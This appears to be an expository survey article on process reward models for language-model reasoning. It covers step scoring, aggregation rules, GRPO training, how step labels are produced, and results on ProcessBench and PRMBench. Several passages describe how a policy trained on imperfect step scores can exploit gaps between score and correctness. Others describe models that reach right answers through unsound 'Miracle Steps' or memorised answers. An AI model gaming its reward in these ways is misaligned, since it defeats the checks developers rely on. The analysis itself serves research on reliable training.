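# When Step-Level Rewards Can Be Trusted as a Measure of Correct Reasoning

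## Process reward models and how training uses them

A process reward model (PRM), usually a language model with further training, scores each step of a written solution. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to steer the search for one, or to train another model to reason better. In each case, the score is a proxy for whether the step is correct. Relying on this proxy is especially risky in training, because training changes the solutions that the PRM has to score. Most research on how reliable PRMs remain during training concerns mathematics problems and open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so its findings may not apply to larger models or to fields where correctness is harder to define.

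### Steps, chains and scores

Take a small problem: let a = 2·3 and b = 5 − 1, and find a + b. A language model might write:

1. a = 2·3 = 6
2. b = 5 − 1 = 4
3. a + b = 10

A chain is a written solution divided into steps. When the model that writes the chains is being trained, it is called the policy. Where to divide a chain into steps is a design choice. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose tables include work from 2026, describes methods that score single tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), methods that merge neighbouring steps, and one method that divides the chain according to the model's confidence.

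An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the example, a program compares 10 with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Where no reference answer exists, developers can train an outcome reward model, which reads the whole chain and predicts whether it ends correctly. A PRM works at a finer grain. It reads the problem and the chain up to step i and returns a step score,

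r_i = PRM(problem, s_1, …, s_i),

typically a number between 0 and 1. Discriminative PRMs output the number directly. Generative PRMs first write a critique of the step and derive the number from it, which takes more computation. What the number estimates depends on the labels behind it: some PRMs learn whether a step is correct, others how likely the chain is to reach the right answer from there.

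### From step scores to a chain score

An aggregation rule combines a chain's step scores into one number, the chain score, so that whole chains can be compared. Suppose a PRM scores the three steps above as 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90. Suppose the policy also writes a second chain with an arithmetic error in the middle step (b = 5 − 1 = 3, so a + b = 9), and the PRM scores its steps as 0.98, 0.50 and 0.98. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic that follows from them is general.

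| Aggregation rule | Correct chain (answer 10) | Flawed chain (answer 9) | Higher chain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.82 | Flawed |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 | Correct |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.98 | Flawed |

The PRM detected the error, since it gave the faulty step the lowest of all six scores. Taking the mean dilutes that low score with two high ones, and the last-score rule discards it. Taking the minimum preserves it, but a single undeserved low score on a sound step then gives a correct chain a low overall score.

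The choice of rule sometimes matters very little. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step scores together, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is read as a probability. When their PRM picked the best of 1,860 chains per problem, the product led to the right answer on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. They noted that the product slightly penalises long chains. Both rules give a chain a low score if any one step scores low, so their similar results don't show how either compares with the mean or the last score. Liu and colleagues cite a later comparison in which the best rule depended on the PRM's design.

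### Choosing, searching and training

The uses of a PRM differ in how much optimization pressure they put on its scores, and best-of-N selection applies the least. The policy generates N chains for a problem, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring chain supplies the answer. The policy does not change, so a scoring error affects only that answer. The pressure still rises with N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a chain that scores well for reasons other than correct reasoning. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild form of this on the easiest fifth of problems, where their outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of chains grew, while their PRM's accuracy held steady.

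Guided search uses the PRM while the chain is still incomplete. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps only a fixed number of partial chains. If the policy proposes both b = 4 and b = 3 as the second step and the search can keep only one, it chooses the step scored 0.60 over the one scored 0.50, and the chain that ends in 9 is never completed. If the scores were reversed, there would be no chain ending in 10. Plain beam search cannot return to an abandoned branch, though some other search methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, can.

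The gains from search can look large. For a 2-billion-parameter policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues list about 20% accuracy for best-of-N with an outcome reward model and about 28% for beam search with a PRM, both read off published plots. Because the two setups differ in both search method and reward model, the whole difference cannot be attributed to step scores.

Reinforcement learning applies the most pressure, because it uses the scores to change the policy. A common algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out as follows. For each problem the policy writes a group of G chains, and chain i receives a reward R_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each chain,

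A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, commonly trains a second network to supply the baseline, whereas GRPO computes it from the group.

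Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in scores into a large update. If the two chains from the table form a group, an outcome reward gives the correct chain 1 and the flawed chain 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The PRM's mean-rule scores are 0.80 for the correct chain and 0.82 for the flawed one. The mean is then 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The 0.02 gap in the PRM's scores produces an update as strong as the outcome reward's, but in the opposite direction. Real groups are larger and the effect is less stark, but small scoring errors can still have a large effect on the update whenever the chains in a group have similar scores.

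Repeated updates make this worse because each one shifts the policy towards the kinds of chains the PRM scored highly before. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *EST-PRM* that a PRM used in training must keep its scores aligned with correctness as the policy moves towards high-scoring chains, which is a stronger condition than agreeing with labels on ordinary chains. Otherwise, the policy can exploit any systematic gap between score and correctness.

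### Where the idea came from, and why it appeals

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). Liu and colleagues report that when reward models picked among finished solutions, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 14.8% with an outcome reward model and 14.1% with a PRM. The difference was larger in the reasoning, where errors in intermediate steps fell from 4.4% to 3.5%.

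A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They built their large PRM from GPT-4 and trained it on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. On 500 held-out MATH problems it reached 78.2%, against 72.4% for the outcome reward model. The two models' training sets were not comparable, so the team also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, and step-level feedback did better there too. They measured all results by best-of-N selection and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The best-known result in favour of PRMs therefore comes from the use that puts the least optimization pressure on the scores.

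PRMs are useful for training because they help with what researchers call credit assignment. An outcome reward of 0 for the flawed chain counts against all three of its steps, including a = 6, which was correct. A PRM can show that the first error was at step 2. Lightman and colleagues point out that most chains on hard problems contain an error, so learning only that a chain failed adds little. They also saw a safety advantage in rewarding reasoning that people endorse, since rewarding results alone can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Once trained, a PRM can score solutions to new problems without a reference answer.

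Using a PRM does not guarantee this finer credit. Standard GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a chain, so if the reward is a single chain score, training cannot use the location of the error. Liu and colleagues describe variants of GRPO that address this, including VPPO and PRPO. VPPO uses the PRM to find the first wrong step, rewards what comes before it and penalises only what follows. PRPO turns scores for segments of a chain into separate advantages for their tokens.

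### When a reward is load-bearing

A reward is load-bearing when the result of training depends on the reward being accurate and no other signal would correct its errors. A PRM can influence every update without being load-bearing if another signal corrects its errors.

PROF, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses a PRM as a filter alongside a check on the answer. It keeps chains with correct answers and high PRM scores, and chains with wrong answers and low PRM scores. If the flawed chain has a PRM score of 0.82, the filter may drop it from the training data and lose a useful example, but the answer 9 still earns no reward. If the PRM is the only reward, the policy learns to write the chain that ends in 9 under the mean rule.

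Many designs fall between these two, and whether they rank chains correctly depends on the weights. Suppose the reward is the PRM's chain score plus w for a correct answer. In the example, the PRM scores the flawed chain 0.02 higher, so the answer check restores the right order only if w is greater than 0.02. A larger PRM error would require a larger w. A small outcome reward therefore doesn't guarantee the right order, and choosing w requires knowing roughly how wrong the PRM can be.

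Whether training relies on the PRM also depends on which result is meant. A third chain might compute b = 5 − 1 = 3 and then a + b = 6 + 3 = 10. Its two errors cancel, so it passes the answer check. PAPO, a method from 2026, applies its step-based reward only to compare chains whose answers are correct, and for a chain like this one the PRM is the only signal that could detect the errors. PAPO therefore relies on the PRM for sound reasoning but not for accurate answers.

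### How far current training depends on PRMs

Shihab and colleagues argue that language-model training increasingly depends on PRMs, and this is their main reason for wanting stress tests. They cite seven systems from 2026: SDPO, G-OPD, REOPOLD, Nemotron-Cascade 2, OpenClaw-RL, RLSD and SRPO. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active at a time, reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They say these systems combine dense feedback, self-distillation, sample routing and reward-based filtering, and that all of them rely on evaluators that assign credit to intermediate steps. PRMs are one class of such evaluators.

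The last step of this argument is poorly supported. Six of the seven papers have distillation or self-distillation in their titles. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token, and in self-distillation the teacher is a version of the student itself. This feedback is denser than a PRM's, but it measures closeness to the teacher and requires no model that scores steps for correctness. The titles don't rule out a PRM at some stage of these systems, but the introduction to *EST-PRM* does not identify one in any of them, so the list is evidence that dense feedback is spreading, not that these systems rely on PRMs.

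The survey by Liu and colleagues is better evidence, and it supports a more modest conclusion. It lists 17 methods that use process-level rewards in reinforcement learning and six more that it classes as hybrids of process and outcome rewards. The distinction is not sharp, since several of the 17, including PRIME, PRPO and ARBOR, also use an outcome or base reward. In a few methods, training comes close to depending on the process reward. The clearest example is uPRM, which trains its PRM without step labels or checks on final answers and then uses it as a reward. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the need for PRMs in reinforcement learning as still under debate, and they observe that practitioners often combine process rewards with outcome rewards or automatic checks.

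One doubt is whether step scores add enough information. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use the report on DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, as their main example of effective training with outcome-level rewards alone. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Jia and colleagues, which found that outcome feedback can be as statistically efficient as step feedback when the training data cover the possible chains well enough. The other doubt is whether step scores are reliable. In PAPO's experiments, training collapsed when it used only the PRM's reward. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether such failures are inherent in PRMs or result from poor implementation.

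None of this measures how common PRMs are. Liu and colleagues left out work that relies only on rule-based or automatically checkable rewards, so their list shows that research on PRMs is active but not what share of all training uses them. A survey of published methods also cannot cover training runs that developers do not describe.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to rewards that a program can check, and they note that no such check exists for open-ended questions, creative writing or many tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Developers who want to train on those tasks turn to learned reward models and to language models acting as judges, whose scores are still proxies. A PRM used this way would have no answer check alongside it, so training would depend on its scores from the first update. Yet most of the evidence on whether PRMs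 can be relied on to this degree comes from mathematics, where an answer check is usually available.

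## What counts as a correct step

Two PRMs can score the same step differently even if both have learned their labels perfectly, because the labels can measure different things. A label may record whether the step is valid given what precedes it, how likely the chain so far is to lead to the right answer, or how much the step changed that likelihood.

### Validity, chance of success and progress

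Validity depends only on the problem and the text so far. Given a = 6 and b = 4, the step a + b = 10 is valid no matter which model wrote it or what comes next. The chance of success also depends on who finishes the chain. If a model M continues after step i, the chance is

Q_i = P(M reaches the right final answer | problem, s_1, …, s_i),

and the change that step i makes is

A_i = Q_i − Q_{i−1}.

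*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) calls this change "progress". The technical term is "advantage", but here it applies to a single step, whereas GRPO's advantage compares whole chains.

"Rewarding Progress" argues that developers should reward a step for how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, not for its validity. It says process rewards exist to help a model find right answers, and a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. The paper also objects to rewarding the chance of success alone, because that credits a step for the position it started from. In its example, a beam search can keep two partial chains. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by the chance of success after each step keeps the first and drops the second.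 In tests on Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among finished chains, for the same amount of computation.

Progress depends on M, which is difficult to choose. If M is the policy itself, adding progress to an outcome reward doesn't change the training update, because standard algorithms already compute that quantity. A very weak M fails from almost any partial solution and a very strong one succeeds from almost any, so most steps show almost no progress with either. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model of suitable strength, which they call a prover. They add progress to the outcome reward rather than replacing it, so their results don't support training on progress without an answer check.

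### Hard cases

Suppose a model solves the small sum from the previous section 90% of the time. The table lists some steps it might write, with invented chances. The last row is a step from another problem, where the model sets out to add the integers from 1 to 10,000 one at a time and will reach its output limit long before it finishes.

| Step | Valid? | Chance afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
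| Restating the problem | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| b = 5 − 1 = 3 | No | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Correcting b to 4, after b = 3 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| a + b = 6 + 3 = 9, after b = 3 | Disputable | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| A correct addition in the hopeless method | Yes | 0.02 | 0 |

A true restatement is valid and leaves the chance of success high, so a PRM trained on either validity or chance of success should score it well. Only a measure of progress gives it no credit. With the hopeless method, each addition is valid but the chance of success is close to zero. Measuring progress doesn't reveal the problem midway through such a chain, because the chance fell when the model chose the method and later steps don't change it.

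A wrong step such as b = 3 remains invalid even if the model later repairs it, but the repair earns back the 0.60 of progress that the step lost. The progress of all the steps in any chain adds up to the final chance minus the initial one, so a chain that errs and recovers earns the same total as one that never erred.

The step a + b = 9 is false, but it follows from b = 3. A labeller who checks whether each step follows from the last will accept it, while one who checks whether each statement is true will reject it. Its progress is negative because the model is less likely to go back and find the slip once it has written down an answer, a reason unrelated to the arithmetic in the step.

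### Labelling only up to the first error

Most developers avoid the disputable case by labeling steps only up to the first wrong one. Lightman and colleagues did this in PRM800K, their set of human step labels, for practical reasons. It simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because both kinds of label carry the same information on a correct chain, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake on a flawed one. It also controlled the labeling cost, because when a problem has no easily checked answer, labelers already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces uPRM, gives a conceptual reason, that it may be unclear what makes a step correct after the first error. Benchmarks often follow the same convention, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars*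 (2025) lists several whose task is to locate the first wrong step.

In the training objective that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, the PRM's step scores r_1, r_2, … give a probability for each possible position of the first error:

P(first error at step j) = r_1 × … × r_{j−1} × (1 − r_j).

The flawed chain from the previous section has scores 0.98, 0.50 and 0.98. The probability that its first error is at step 2 is 0.98 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.49, and the probability that it has no error is 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.98, or about 0.48. Training raises the probability of the labelled position. If the label is step 2, that probability does not depend on the third score, r_3, so the PRM learns nothing from this chain about what r_3 should be.

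The PRM still produces a third score when someone uses it. The mean rule gives that score the same weight as the other two, and the last-score rule uses it alone. A developer who combines step scores in either way is relying on the PRM to score a step beyond the point where its training labels stopped.

The convention also fits poorly with models that correct themselves. If a solution has b = 3 at step 2 but later corrects it and ends in 10, step 2 gets a negative label and the later steps get none, so the labels don't record the correction. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different rule in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, where they instructed a language model to look for flawed reasoning but not to count slips that the solution itself corrected. Either rule is defensible, but if a PRM is trained under one and tested under the other, differences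 in definition will look like mistakes by the PRM.

### Where the labels come from

For PRM800K, people read solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant correct and reasonable, and negative meant incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral covered ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones and technically valid ones that were poor suggestions. A correct step could be marked neutral if it was part of a hopeless method. Even these labels therefore do not measure validity alone, and users of the data must decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

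Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best PRM at the time, which they retrained as labels arrived. Apart from occasional errors in grading the answers, each of these solutions contained at least one step that the PRM had misjudged. This selection made each label more informative, but it weighted the dataset towards solutions with wrong answers.

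Human labels are expensive, and Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang, Li and colleagues published in 2024, replaces them with sampling. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how they applied it at Alibaba's Qwen team:

1. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each.
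2. They split each solution into steps at the blank lines.
3. From the end of each step, a model wrote eight independent continuations, and the team compared each final answer with the known one.
4. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeeded. A hard label is 1 if any of the eight succeeded and 0 if none did.
5. They discarded all steps after the first one labelled 0.

This procedure estimates Q_i, the chance of success, without a person or model judging the step. The estimate is considerably noisy. For n continuations and a true success rate p, the share that succeeds has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 8, that is about 0.18, so a soft label of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. The estimate of progress is even noisier because it is the difference between two such estimates. If both rates are near 0.5 and each estimate uses its own eight continuations,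 the standard deviation is about 0.25, larger than the gain of 0.20 in Setlur and colleagues' illustration.

Hard labels introduce errors that are biased in a known direction. Suppose a step is wrong, but the continuing model recovers from it 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, giving the step a good label, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. More sampling increases this chance, to about 81% with 16 continuations. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid step on a hard problem, the chance that the step gets a bad label after eight continuations is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

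Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step counts as correct would catch more wrong steps but also reject more valid ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, results got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend accepting a step if any continuation succeeds. That advice reflects which errors do less harm in their setting, with eight continuations and competition-style mathematics. It would fail badly on yes-or-no questions, where a model that guesses gets at least one of eight continuations right 99.6% of the time.

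The remaining source of step labels is a language model acting as judge. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution, and told it to analyse the paragraphs in order and stop at the first error. This method is meant to assess validity directly and needs no reference answer, but the labels will miss any errors that the judge can't detect.

Some developers combine labels from different sources. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) worked on biology questions, such as whether switching off one gene in a liver-cancer cell line affects the expression of another. Experts could not label steps at that scale, so the team took a majority vote over several judge labels and several continuation labels, with a success threshold of 0.5. Such a vote can cancel independent mistakes, but it also combines validity and the chance of success in one label. When the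 two differ, the label depends on how many voters of each kind the developer included.

### What happened when the Qwen team compared them

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct solution in full. They also measured final-answer accuracy when each PRM picked the best of eight solutions.

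| Labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K (grade school) | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad) | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Judge, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

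Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the label source, because they use the same solutions. In those rows, the judge's labels beat the continuation labels by 6.4 points on average. The human labels did ten points better than the judge's with less than a third of the data, but they covered different solutions to different problems, so we can't credit the whole lead to human judgement.

The averages understate the effect of problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, continuation labels gave the best PRM of the four, probably because a competent model nearly always succeeds from a valid step there, so eight failures in a row are good evidence of an error. On Omni-MATH, the same PRM located the first error in 12.1% of flawed chains and accepted 54.4% of correct ones, compared with 22.3% and 95.4% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. The arithmetic above would predict this for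 problems on which the model often fails even from a valid step.

Continuation labels on Qwen solutions ranked first on best-of-8 accuracy, and human labels ranked third. The spread is only 1.6 points, and simple majority voting, at 66.2, beat all four. The reversal still makes sense, because a PRM does well on best-of-8 by predicting right answers, which is what continuation labels measure, but does well on ProcessBench by finding invalid steps. The low F1 scores therefore show that continuation labels are a poor substitute for validity, but not whether they are good estimates of the chance of success.

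Two further results support this. The team kept only the solutions on which the judge and the continuations agreed about the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that subset did roughly as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. The best rule for combining step scores also depended on the labels. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or judge labels. If each score is already the chance that the whole chain will succeed, multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. For example, three steps at 0.5 give a product of 0.125 for a chain whose chance of success is 0.5.

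### A score with a reliability attached

Since continuation labels are noisy counts, a PRM can learn to report how firmly the counts support its score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built BetaPRM to do this. For each step it outputs a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

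σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

A score of 0.6 has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.20 when the concentration κ is 5, and 0.05 when κ is 95. The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each point. An ordinary process reward model (PRM) is trained to match the fraction that succeeded, so 8 out of 16 becomes a target of 0.5. BetaPRM is instead trained to assign a high probability to the observed count. Its loss is large when κ is high and the predicted mean μ is far from the observed fraction, and an extra penalty discourages high κ wherever the two differ.

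In tests on mathematics problems with images, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the reliability to penalise chains with many uncertain steps raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM. Detection of wrong steps hardly changed, with overall F1 between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher, depending on the base model. The detection test applied a threshold to the score and did not use κ, so it gives no evidence that low reliability marks the steps a PRM gets wrong.

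There is good reason to doubt that it would, because σ describes uncertainty about the chance of success, including the scatter from drawing only 16 continuations, and not whether the step is valid. In the chain from the previous section, b = 3 is followed by 6 + 3 = 10. Once the chain contains 10, nearly every continuation will reach the right answer, so a well-trained BetaPRM should give that last step a high score and a high reliability, both of which would be accurate even though the step is wrong. The reliability is also specific to the model that wrote the continuations and to chains like those in the training data, and a policy moves away from both as it is trained.

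### Right answers from unsound steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. An outcome reward credits those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones.

Mang and colleagues had people check the reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, sampled four solutions to each of 170 competition problems, and gave them to four annotators with advanced mathematical training. Of 403 solutions with right answers, the annotators judged 152 unsound, or about 38%. The flaws fell into six kinds:

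- Neglected preconditions (34 cases), such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.
- Numerical coincidence (22), such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.
- Overgeneralisation (21), where the model tests a few values and declares a rule.
- "Miracle Steps" (21), where a confused derivation is followed abruptly by the correct expression.
- Unverified assumptions (18), such as taking a triangle to be equilateral when the extreme case happens to be so.
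- Errors that do not reach the answer (15), such as finding x = −5 in place of 5 when the question is about |x|.

The largest group shows that validity, too, depends on the standard applied. Dividing by x without first ruling out zero does no harm if x turns out to be 2, so a labeller who checks calculations would pass the step, but one who wants a proof would not. When Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an automatic judge, it missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people had found unsound, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 that people had accepted. They describe its false rejections as very few, yet these made up nearly a quarter of all its rejections. A PRM trained on such labels would learn either a stricter standard of correctness than the annotators' or the judge's errors.

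Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. The team picked 32 problems on which every right answer from its own model had been unsound, and collected one solution per problem from each of four leading models of 2025. Among right answers, people found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, whose terse solutions were hard to assess. These are not general error rates, because the team chose problems likely to elicit unsound reasoning.

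Miracle Steps are the most troubling kind for labeling steps by continuation. To find out where the sudden correct answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and examined its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. This fits the explanation that the model remembers some answers from its training data, but the link is a correlation, and the researchers accept that guessable answers or problem-specific shortcuts may contribute. In any of these cases, a model that can reach the answer without the derivation can also reach it from a wrong step, and its successful continuations will then give that step a good label.

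Labels based on final answers have the same weakness, which affects stress tests as well as training, since *EST-PRM* also relies on these labels. Lightman and colleagues trained small outcome reward models on identical solutions, labelled either by checking the final answer or by using their large PRM to judge the whole solution. The PRM's labels produced the better reward model, and they attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

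## Agreement with labels, and wrong steps scored as correct

A PRM's scores have to match held-out labels, however the developer defines a correct step. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because most steps are correct, so a PRM that accepted every step would agree with most labels and detect no errors. Benchmarks therefore measure wrong and correct steps separately, and for many PRMs the two results differ widely.

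### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, four public test sets that range from grade-school to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the team chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Models divide their solutions into steps inconsistently, so a language model re-split them to make each step a complete piece of reasoning. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution, counting miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors.

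Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more read it, until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because the experts could not agree, and 3,400 remained. The benchmark is therefore probably easier than a training run, where the PRM also has to score solutions that experts would disagree on and nobody cleans up the policy's steps first.

Under the F1 score described earlier, a PRM gets credit for a flawed chain by locating the first error and for a correct chain by accepting every step. A PRM that accepts everything therefore scores zero. The table gives some of the launch results, in per cent. The last three models are general language models that the team prompted to find the error.

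| Model | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, correct | OlympiadBench, flawed | OlympiadBench, correct | Average F1, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 | 91.7 | 15.0 | 71.1 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 17.9 | 31.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |
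| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |

Every PRM did better on correct chains than on flawed ones. A low pass rate on flawed chains does not by itself prove that a PRM accepts wrong steps, because it can also fail a flawed chain by rejecting a sound step before the error. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 31.9% of correct OlympiadBench chains in full, so it probably also rejected sound steps in many of the flawed ones.

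The experts also found errors in many solutions with right answers. The share rose with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This matters for PRMs trained only on final answers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains one by assuming that a chain with a right answer contains no wrong step, and tests how well it copes when 5% to 20% of the chains labelled correct are flawed. That range includes the share that Zheng and colleagues found on MATH, but the shares they found on olympiad problems are higher.

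*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found few such chains. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and reports that the answer and the reasoning almost never differed in correctness. It attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to reach the right one through invalid reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro instead chose the better of two responses, a task where guessing is easy, it gave a flawed critique alongside a correct choice 26.1% of the time. The number of possible answers cannot account for the 18.8% that experts found on MATH. The two studies used different solutions and different judges, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

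### PRMBench

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses deliberately inserted errors, whereas ProcessBench uses errors that models made naturally. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, or a theorem applied where it does not hold. The benchmark has 6,216 chains in nine categories, averaging 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are labelled as errors. One small category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the chains and judged over 92% of the modifications correct.

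Here a PRM must classify every step, including those after the first error. The overall PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for finding correct steps and one for finding wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 chains. The best models at launch were Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, both at 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 chains. Among PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 68.2 with 72 billion parameters and 65.5 with 7 billion, and Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, worse than guessing.

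Some of the steps labelled as errors are true. Two of the nine categories cover redundant and circular reasoning, in which a step may be valid but unnecessary. Based on the average number of errors per chain in each category, these two account for a little over a quarter of all error steps. Even outside those categories, irrelevant steps can be labelled as errors. In one example from Song and colleagues, the solution needs a product of squared sines but wrongly introduces the formula for a sum of sines. The next step states that formula correctly but is labelled as an error. A PRM that measures validity should accept that step, and the benchmark will record a false acceptance.

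A version of the benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology gives rare evidence from outside mathematics. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs do worse there. The average PRM scored about two points lower in biology and chemistry, but the overall scores are not comparable. The biology and chemistry sets lack the category of correct solutions, on which PRMs average 95.3. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored higher, at 73.7 in biology and 71.4 in chemistry.

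Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detected late errors better than early ones. In ProcessBench, a large share of the first errors on GSM8K and MATH occur within the first four steps. If both patterns hold for the chains a policy generates, these PRMs are worst at detecting errors where errors are most common. Missing an early error matters because it can invalidate the later steps that depend on it.

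### Results since the launches

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released shortly after ProcessBench, has remained hard to beat. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured its F1 scores as 81.8 on GSM8K, 77.2 on MATH, 66.7 on OlympiadBench and 66.1 on Omni-MATH. (The paper appears to swap two columns for Omni-MATH, so the F1 given here is calculated from the pass rates.) The average is about 73, compared with 56.5 for the best PRM when ProcessBench launched. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported that a new method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the older model was still the strongest overall among the PRMs compared. The paper attributes this to the Qwen model's large additional supply of step labels.

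General reasoning models can write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and one of them, o1-mini, scored 87.9 in 2024, well above any of these PRMs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the limits of automated checking. Developers use smaller PRMs partly because general reasoning models cost more to run on every step of every chain in training.

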